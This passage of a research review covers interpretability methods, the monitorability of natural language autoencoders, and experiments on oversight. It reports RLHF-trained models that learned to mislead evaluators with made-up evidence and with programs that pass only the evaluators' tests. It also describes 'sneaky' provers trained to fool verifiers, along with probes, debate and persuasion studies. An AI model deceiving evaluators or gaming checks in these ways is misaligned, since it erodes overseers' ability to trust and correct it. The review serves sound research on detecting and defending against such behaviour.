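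*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two checks for any method of scoring descriptions of neurons. One tests whether the score falls when a description misses inputs it should cover, and the other tests whether it falls when a description covers too many inputs. Several common measures, including recall, fail at least one of these checks.

### Scoring a description on all the inputs

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a way to use human raters that avoids this flaw. Their raters look at 15 images at a time and select those that contain a given concept, such as a lizard, without seeing the neuron's activations or judging whether a description suits it. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the raters' selections and the neuron's activity across the whole image collection.

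Doing this in full, with three people labelling every image, would cost about $600 for a single description. Most images also lack any given concept, so even a small error rate can produce more false sightings than correct ones. Crowd workers mislabelled about 13% of images in a trial. At that rate, the pet example would have 117 false sightings of dogs among the 900 photographs without one, and 87 correct sightings.

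Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost of their main study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 in two ways. They showed raters mostly the images that matter most to the correlation, which they selected with the help of an image-recognition model. They also combined the ratings in a way that accounts for the expected rate of error. This second step can include the same model's prediction of whether the concept is present, in which case the score depends partly on the model. They also report scores that combine the human ratings without that prediction.

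The main study covered 200 neurons from two image networks, each described by five methods. The best method averaged a correlation of about 0.19, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Two recent methods that use large language models to write detailed descriptions did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two methods focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes their descriptions too specific. The best method was the only one designed to fit the neuron's whole range of activity.

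A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Rater error explains some of the shortfall, but many neurons may also not match any single human concept. Descriptions that combined several concepts did score higher in an automated evaluation. For one of the networks, letting the best method use about two concepts instead of one raised its score from 0.30 to 0.35.

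The method asks raters only about what they can see, such as whether a photograph contains a lizard. They don't have to judge whether a neuron represents lizards, which they can't see. This resembles forward simulation. The raters were not specialists, however, so descriptions that need expert knowledge might score unfairly low. The score also measures only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. And because the score depends on one collection of images, a neuron that behaves like BERT's neuron 221 could still get a high score for a meaning that holds only in that collection.

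### Text generated from activations

A short phrase can't convey much about what a network represents at a given moment, so researchers have begun training language models to describe activations directly.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, inserted a feature into a language model as if it were a word and trained the model to describe the inputs that activate it. The training examples were automatically generated descriptions, chosen because they predicted the feature's activity well. For features not used in training, another model rated the trained model's descriptions 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing ones. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training set scored 58.5, so the model had learned to do more than reuse training descriptions. The trained model's descriptions also predicted when a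 feature would be active about as well as the existing ones did.

The researchers also trained models to predict the results of experiments. In one example, the explaining model has to predict whether a model's output on "Paris is the capital of" changes when the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". Anyone can check whether such a prediction is wrong, whereas the feature descriptions contain any errors the automated procedure made.

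A *natural language autoencoder* needs no existing descriptions. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains how it works:

1. A language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes an English text about it.
2. Another model, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation points in nearly the same direction as the original.

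The text has to carry information about the activation for the reconstructor to work, but the training doesn't require the text's claims to be true. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started the training with implausible texts. The resulting system's reconstructions captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal system. A language model judged only 0.7% of the first system's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal system. Both percentages are low, although Denamganaï notes that nobody established how reliable that judge was.

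### Accounts with one false claim

Denamganaï tested whether such texts can separate a true account of an activation from a false one. He used a publicly released system and one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations with a chatbot. From each pair of candidate texts, the system's own reconstructor selected the one that let it rebuild the real activation more closely.

The right text won all 320 comparisons against texts about other conversations. Denamganaï then had another language model alter one, two or four claims in the right text while leaving 96% to 98% of the wording intact. In one case, it changed a claim that the user was asking about trademark compliance to say copyright compliance. The original won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against the altered versions. When one claim was false, the original won 60.2%, but the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so this could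 be chance. If the true rate is 60.2%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5.

The reconstructor was sensitive mainly to wording. A single false claim increased its error in rebuilding the activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with nearly 24 degrees for a text about a different conversation. Rephrasing the original without changing its meaning increased the error far more than a false claim did, by 1.78 degrees. However, when words were replaced without making a claim false, the original won about half the time, so the 60% may reflect a faint sensitivity to truth.

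No people took part. Denamganaï considers the result an upper limit on what a human monitor could get from the texts, because the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser and could compare each candidate with the real activation, which a person never sees. That seems too strong, since someone who had read the conversation would know whether it was about trademarks or copyright. Denamganaï has not yet run that comparison. Without the conversation, a person would have only the texts, in which "trademark" and "copyright" are equally plausible, so people would probably struggle, but this has not been measured.

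The test also assumes that the verbaliser's original text was true. Zhang and Turner's figures suggest that many of its claims may have been false. Replacing one false claim with another should make little difference to any judge, so false originals could explain some of the poor result. The test covers only claims about what was in the conversation, but the claims that matter most for oversight are about what a model plans or intends, which a reader can't look up.

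### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It shows that a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews with some success using the activations of a BERT network with entirely random weights. Presumably the activations still contained enough information about the words in the reviews.

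Méloux and colleagues propose extending Adebayo and colleagues' test to every interpretability method. Researchers would apply the same analysis to the trained network and to copies with random weights, and accept a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. Méloux and colleagues also suggest other comparisons, such as randomising one layer at a time or using a partly trained network. These comparisons take little effort because a copy of a network is easy to randomise.

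Researchers could apply the same idea to ratings by mixing accounts from a trained network with accounts from a random one, hiding which is which, and seeing how often people endorse each. That would supply the false items that studies of faithfulness usually lack. Bolukbasi and colleagues did much the same with their random directions, and people could not tell the difference. However, Denamganaï's results suggest that the test would be too easy. His judge easily distinguished an account of the right activation from an account of something else entirely, but it failed when the false account was nearly right, as a translation that misleads people probably would be.

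Comparisons with random networks also can't show which account to choose when several fit the trained network. Méloux and colleagues think the existence of several fitting accounts is the deeper problem. Networks often have more than one pathway that would produce the same output, so switching one off may change nothing, just as deleting a repeated fact changed nothing in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. Researchers can then find incompatible accounts that pass the same tests.

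Some of these methods' findings do hold up. When Méloux and colleagues applied their test to classifiers trained on activations, it eliminated some findings but only shrank others. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, maps for images with several objects picked out the object that decided the label, and they looked quite different from a random network's maps. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions in BERT that seem to keep their meaning across novels and Wikipedia passages. For about 6% of the pairs of words and neurons, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, along the neuron's range in both sources. That is roughly twice the share expected by chance, given how common such trends were in each.

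*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons with a narrower function may be easier to describe correctly. It studies neurons that help a model predict one particular next word and that respond most strongly to examples from at least two different kinds of text. Switching off a connected part of the network, called an attention head, made the word less likely, and the drop was larger when that head had been active. This tests the effect of components connected to the neuron, which a rater looking at its top examples does not see.

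The most persuasive evidence for text generated from activations comes from tests with planted secrets. Denamganaï describes work by Karvonen and colleagues on *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles recovered information that researchers had trained into a model but that appeared nowhere in its conversations. Other researchers he cites found that such methods can pass standard tests by using the conversation alone, and that the explaining models often repeat information from their own training. Neither source would reveal a planted secret. The researchers also know what they planted, so they can score the answer without relying on anyone's opinion of how well it reads.

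## Experiments in which models were trained to win human approval

Most of the explanations described so far did not come from models trained to convince people. Kim and colleagues showed people arguments that ChatGPT wrote when asked, and even the misleading bail summary was not improved using feedback from the experts it fooled. A reporter trained on human endorsement would be improved using such feedback, so approval rates from ordinary user studies may understate how often people would endorse its false answers.

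Developers already train chatbots in a similar way, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People rate a model's answers or choose between them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. It costs less than asking people, but it also copies their mistakes.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

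To see how training for approval can separate approval from correctness, suppose a model is right half the time and can argue for its answers in two ways.

| | Approved when right | Approved when wrong | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Argument with a made-up statistic | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |

A model that argues plainly would gain 7.5 points of approval if it learned to be right every time, which may be beyond its ability. It would gain 20 points immediately by making up a statistic. After that, always being right would add only 2.5 points, so training would do little to encourage accuracy. People's approval would also be weaker evidence that an answer is right, with its likelihood ratio falling from 1.33 to 1.07.

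### Approval that rises without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead human evaluators. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs to solve assigned problems.

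The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the collection, because evaluators in a pilot had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

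People judged the models' output from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who evaluated answers to questions had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten who evaluated programs were students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong output approved, before and after |
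|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the increase in that column.

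The error rates give a rough idea of how well approval indicated that an answer was right. If a model is right half the time, as the question-answering model roughly was, the approval rate for its right answers exceeds the rate for its wrong ones by 100 percentage points minus twice people's error rate. With the ChatbotArena reward, this gap shrank from about 18 points to about 4. With the other reward, it fell from about 14 points to about −17, so people approved wrong answers more often than right ones, and approval was evidence that an answer was wrong (a likelihood ratio below 1).

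Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. After training, it argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs had become better at passing those tests. In one case, a program written after training passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the original collection. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the original tests but failed the evaluator's checks.

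The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They spent slightly longer on the programs and used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for most people to read in three minutes. The researchers did not test whether more time would have protected the evaluators from being misled.

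When models were rewarded only for right answers, or for programs that passed all the tests, correctness improved and approval of wrong output rose much less than when models were rewarded for human approval. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the approval reward caused the problem.

### Whether the training was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the question-answering experiment when they tried to build on this work. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer and the reward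 models could not recognise one, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the ChatbotArena reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

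They also put the two faults back while keeping the newer model. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or how it answered, as well as on the missing text.

Their results weaken the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, but don't refute it. They re-ran only one of the three cases and used no human evaluators. The model was right 72% of the time, but nobody measured whether people had become more likely to approve its wrong answers. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't repeat the training. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

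Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check everything either. This is a reasonable way to represent an evaluator, but it does not explain why the model answering the questions should lack the passage too.

Chandna and colleagues either gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model or withheld it from both. In the vault case, the reporter would have true information to report, but the owners judging its answers would lack that information. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when only the judge lacks the information.

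If human approval is unreliable, researchers might look for signs of a misleading answer inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The method had detected planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than chance on theirs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a failure as evidence that the probe did not transfer to a new task, rather than that the model has no internal sign of fabrication. The model may also not have represented its answer as wrong, in which case the probe had nothing to detect.

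### What wins people over

Evidence from outside these training experiments also suggests that raters reward qualities other than truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with the user's mistaken view to one that corrects it. Wen and colleagues point out that the human studies in that paper used a model explicitly instructed to deceive. The results therefore show that people can be misled in this way, but not how often ordinary training produces a model that misleads them.

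Citations can win human approval much as agreement does. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* observes that people must check an answer's citations to tell whether it is sourced or merely looks sourced, and that the collection of human preferences usually skips this laborious step.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current models are when told to persuade. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, participants chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. In the first, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and earned bonuses for changing people's minds. They raised agreement by 8.3 points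 compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the humans did.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of fact-checkable claims they made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Because the limit changed speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

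Across the 13 groups of persuaders compared, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

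The experiment concerned political opinions, which have no answer key, so it can't show how often people endorsed something false. Among people the researchers contacted again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about public opinion but less so about training, because a reward based on approval would use people's immediate judgments.

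### Training a solver to be checkable

Developers can reward a model for convincing a checker while still requiring its answers to be correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling whether it was correct.

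The researchers then trained a solver, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model called the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct, using problems with known answers and a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to write solutions that the verifier would find convincing. In its "helpful" role, it earned a reward for being convincing and correct. In its "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for being convincing and wrong.

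In its sneaky role, the prover produced convincing errors that the verifier learned from in the next round. Over successive rounds, the prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover's solutions also became more accurate, and contractors became better and faster at judging them, although nobody had trained the prover against human readers. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as before training and far more often correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained for correctness alone, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call the legibility tax.

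The sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to judge during training, although the researchers warn that this result came from a pilot with possible design flaws. The same method therefore produces both a solver whose work can be checked and a model skilled at deception, and only the known answers distinguish them.

In a second version of the experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as a developer might reward a reporter for endorsement. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and the researchers then stopped the round and retrained the verifier on the resulting solutions. After several rounds, some of the larger verifiers withstood the full 8,000 training steps. But the retraining again used known answers, and the same flawed pilot found no significant change in how well people judged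 the solutions.

The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training was unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers had not tuned these cases carefully, but they suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the prover's work. That would be a problem for human owners who understand far less than the predictor does.

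The method also does not address faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues explain that a legible solution lets a reader check whether it is right, regardless of how the prover reached it. They suggest having one model solve the problem first and another turn its working into a checkable proof, partly because pressure to make the reasoning itself readable could teach a model to hide its intentions.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver fixed and trains a translator to put its solutions into verifiable form. It reports that the solutions became more readable without losing accuracy, but it judged readability only qualitatively and leaves tests with human readers to future work. The translator also starts from a written solution to a problem whose answer is known, whereas the reporter would start from activations.

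### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They assumed that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. Each argued for one of two answers over three rounds, using at most 150 words per argument. Software compared their quotations with the story and marked the genuine ones. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser with the same quotation tool, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

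When a judge chooses between two answers, the likelihood ratio is the rate of correct choices divided by the rate of wrong ones.

| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Likelihood ratio | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1.5 | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 3.5 | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 7.3 | 76% |

The single adviser still helped people a good deal, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Access to genuine quotations probably explains some of this, and the judges could also question the adviser.

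Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were without training them. They had each model write several versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. When a single adviser argued for an answer, greater persuasiveness made AI judges less accurate, because selection helped wrong answers more than right ones.

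This second result closely resembles the vault example, since the adviser knows the story, the judge doesn't, and selection favours whatever wins approval. It shows approval becoming less informative, and it avoids the problem of missing text that undermined the experiment by Wen and colleagues. However, choosing the best of several arguments applies much weaker pressure than training, and the adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, whereas a reporter could choose its own.

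The claim in the paper's title rests on results from AI judges. Human judges did better with debate than with one adviser, but the researchers tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only with models as judges. They also think their result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell.

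Other results on debate are mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates written by people did not help judges answer hard reading questions under time pressure. Two recent experiments with human judges found gains smaller than those of Khan and colleagues:

- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people already have firm views. Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI model lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate after debate than the human judges, at 78.5% against 70.1%.
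- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared people's answers before and after a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that increase is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

The second paper did not find the same improvement in weaker AI judges, which is a problem for using them in place of people during training.

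Debaters may also be more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports for subjective questions. If this also holds for factual questions, it would help a judge find out what a model believes, which is what a direct translator should report. But the questions in the experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show whether judges ended up closer to the truth.

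### What approval lacks

The more successful experiments all gave the judge or the training process some connection to the truth besides the judge's impression.

| Experiment | What supplemented approval |
|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, main experiment | Nothing |
| Wen and colleagues, reward for correctness | Known answers, which replaced approval |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Known answers, and a sneaky prover that exposed the verifier's weaknesses |
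| Khan and colleagues | An opponent, verified quotations and a word limit |

The vault's owners could train a verifier alongside the reporter on simple scenes, but the checking might not carry over to harder ones. Kirchner and colleagues assume that it carries over to problems without known answers, but did not test this. The owners could also easily impose a word limit, which the results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest would remove some of a fluent reporter's advantage.

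A second reporter could also act as an opponent and argue that the diamond is gone. This would help the owners only if the opponent could point to something they can check. Otherwise its objections could be filler, like the argument against the correct integral in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

The quotation check is the hardest part to reproduce. A program can confirm that a sentence appears in a story by comparing the text, but the predictor's knowledge consists of activations, and no comparable program can confirm that an English sentence accurately describes what those activations represent. The closest substitute is the reconstructor that Denamganaï tested, but a single false claim barely affected it.

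## Studies of experts and of people taught about the model

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the subject and nothing about the particular model. The proposal to treat endorsement as the test of a correct translation allows for better judges, who would first learn how the AI represents the world. People use the word "training" for several kinds of preparation, which the lender's case can separate:

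- A loan officer who has assessed applicants for 20 years has expertise in the subject.
- An engineer who builds lending models has expertise in AI, though perhaps not in this model.
- An officer who takes a lesson on how the lender's model works, or on how to read its explanations, has had instruction.
- An officer who predicts the model's decisions on hundreds of old applications, and learns each time whether she was right, has had practice with feedback.

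The officer could learn how this particular model represents applicants only through instruction and practice. She may know from her 20 years of experience who will repay, but not that the postcode decided the case. However, experts are easier to study than people taught about the model, because researchers can recruit them and don't have to train them.

### Doctors and medical students

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, most of whom were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. They came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both.

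A model trained on real radiology reports generated the written explanations after the system had produced a finding. They therefore sounded like a radiologist's reasoning, regardless of what had led to the finding.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. But across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Written explanations made people more inclined to agree with the AI, which helped when the AI was right.

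Participants liked the text best. They also estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier and were right equally often.

Three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was, which Kayser and colleagues distinguish from whether it was faithful. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its explanation described the X-ray largely correctly, people who saw the text explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation.

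Kayser and colleagues recommend combining text with heat maps because the combination did best when good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions. In those cases, the estimated accuracy from their statistical model was about 84% with the combination, compared with 77% with no explanation. But a doctor can't know in advance whether she is looking at one of those cases, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers included all cases. The experiment had no laypeople, so it can't show how much medical knowledge protected the participants.

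Specialists may gain little from heat maps even when an AI system helps them. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight studies, 15.7% of those reviewed, to have a low risk of bias, including this one.

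In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice when a model was biased. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model favoured heart failure whenever the patient was obese. The clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when shown with heat maps pointing to irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The heat maps gave the clinicians a reason to distrust the model, but the difference between the two drops in accuracy was not statistically significant.

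### Tutors who were harder to persuade

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with laypeople by asking 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The study counted praise as effective if it credited the student's effort rather than talent. GPT-4 labelled each example, and the researchers arranged for 80% of its labels to be right. Some participants also saw GPT-4's written reasoning, or highlighting on the words it identified as important.

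The researchers report people's error rates when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and the likelihood ratios below are calculated from those rates. Participants in the first two rows did not see the AI's label, so those figures show how often their own answers happened to match it.

| Who judged, and what they saw | Matched a right label | Matched a wrong label | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
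| Tutors, no AI label | 74.9% | 51.6% | 1.45 |
| Laypeople, no AI label | 77.7% | 53.6% | 1.45 |
| Tutors, label only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 1.20 |
| Laypeople, label only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 1.15 |
| Tutors, label and reasoning | 84.4% | 75.0% | 1.13 |
| Laypeople, label and reasoning | 88.5% | 79.7% | 1.11 |

Tutors who saw only the label accepted wrong advice less often than laypeople did, but they also rejected right advice more often. Their acceptance was therefore only slightly better evidence than laypeople's that the AI was right. When both groups also saw the written reasoning, they no longer differed statistically significantly in how often they accepted wrong advice.

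The first two rows are more relevant to endorsement than the comparison between the groups. Agreement with the AI's label was better evidence that the label was right when people answered without seeing it than when they saw it and accepted it, because seeing an answer makes people's agreement less independent of it. Each person judged only four wrongly labelled examples in each format, so the ratios are imprecise, but the pattern is the same for tutors and laypeople.

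Laypeople were more accurate overall than the tutors (74.7% against 71.2%), and Chen and colleagues conclude that the tutors relied on the AI too little. That is true of an AI that is right 80% of the time. The tutors would have been more accurate than the laypeople with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, if each group's acceptance rate, averaged over the four formats with AI labels, stayed the same.

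The tutors' expertise at this task is also doubtful. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they judged 69.6% of the examples correctly, compared with 71.4% for laypeople. All participants had taken a short lesson on effective praise before starting, which may have removed any difference between the groups. Professional experience seems to have made the tutors more confident in their answers but not more accurate.

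### Teaching people the subject

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) taught some participants the subject and compared them with those who had not had the lesson. The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and the researchers also told them how faithful each explanation was.

Students and doctors looked at photographs of butterflies and at chest X-rays. The researchers taught both groups to tell monarch butterflies from a similar species, the viceroy, but taught only the students to tell male monarchs from females. They gave no lesson on the X-rays, which the doctors could already read.

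Each image came with a heat map that marked either the part that mattered, such as the spots on a male's wings, or an irrelevant part. It also came with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the explanation matched the model's behaviour, which was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. The researchers explained beforehand how to read the score. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate, asked whether they would recommend it, and converted the answers to a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

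People who knew the subject based their ratings mainly on whether the heat map marked the right place. When the score was high, their ratings were 1.25 to 1.81 points higher if the map marked the right place than if it marked the wrong one. Changing the score from low to high changed their ratings by −0.11 to 0.82 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

The low-score cases are the most informative. A heat map with a score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, so whether it marks the wing spots or the background should not affect how people rate the model. Yet people who knew the subject rated the model 0.95 to 1.47 points higher when the map marked the right place, crediting it with reasoning that, according to the score they were shown, it had not used.

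Han and colleagues also conclude that people without subject knowledge base their trust on faithfulness, but their evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four comparisons that test it was statistically significant, and students judging X-rays hardly responded to the score. The researchers say they kept laypeople's ratings only if the person had misclassified all four images. Someone guessing between two classes would get all four wrong about once in 16 attempts, so it is unclear whom these results describe.

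The experiment is small, and the researchers drew the heat maps and made up the scores. Still, the lesson on butterflies produced the same pattern in students as medical school had in doctors. Once people know what the right answer depends on, they seem to look for it in the explanation. A reporter trained to get their approval would learn to mention the wing spots, whether or not the model had used them.

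### Data scientists and their tools

People who build models professionally should be better able to understand explanations of them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with two widely used tools. The first, a GAM, is a model that adds up a separate effect for each fact about a person, so anyone can plot the effects. The second, SHAP, divides the credit for a more complicated model's prediction among those facts.

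The researchers first watched 11 data scientists use one of the tools on a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had built common faults into the exercise. For example, they had replaced the real age of one in ten high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed this problem, and participants found an average of 2.5 of the six issues. But they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

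The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial on their tool. Depending on the type of chart the tool produced, 1.9% to 5.6% of them accurately described the score on the chart's axis, and about half showed no understanding of it.

For some participants, the researchers rearranged the names of the facts so that the least important ones appeared in the charts as the most important. These participants were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but they were less confident that the model was, even though the researchers had altered only the explanations.

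Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident in the explanations and the model. Kaur and colleagues call these last two correlations strong, but at −0.17 and −0.27 they are weak. People's confidence in their own understanding of the charts correlated more strongly with how accurately they read them (0.49). Accuracy was measured with questions such as which fact the tool ranked third, which people can answer from the chart without knowing whether the chart is correct.

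A later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), included a group with no such tools. The researchers gave 119 machine learning practitioners a similar model and five multiple-choice questions about it and its data. That group had only the ordinary code, with hints on how to analyse the model. The others had charts from GAMs or SHAP, or one of two interactive dashboards.

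| Group | Time taken | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 19.7 minutes | 59.2% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 minutes | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42.4% |
| Microsoft's dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 40.9% |
| Google's dashboard | 4.6 minutes | 41.7% |

The researchers attribute the lower scores to people settling for answers that seemed good enough and relying on tools meant to aid understanding instead of doing the work it requires. The experiment randomly assigned people to groups, so the tools, or the conditions that came with them, probably caused the difference.

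Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so someone who guessed would average 40%. All four groups with tools scored within five points of that. Three of the five options counted as "plausible" answers. Participants with tools chose those 55% to 65% of the time, close to the 60% expected from guessing, so these choices are weak evidence that the charts drew people towards plausible answers. Many participants may have hurried, since everyone received the same $25.

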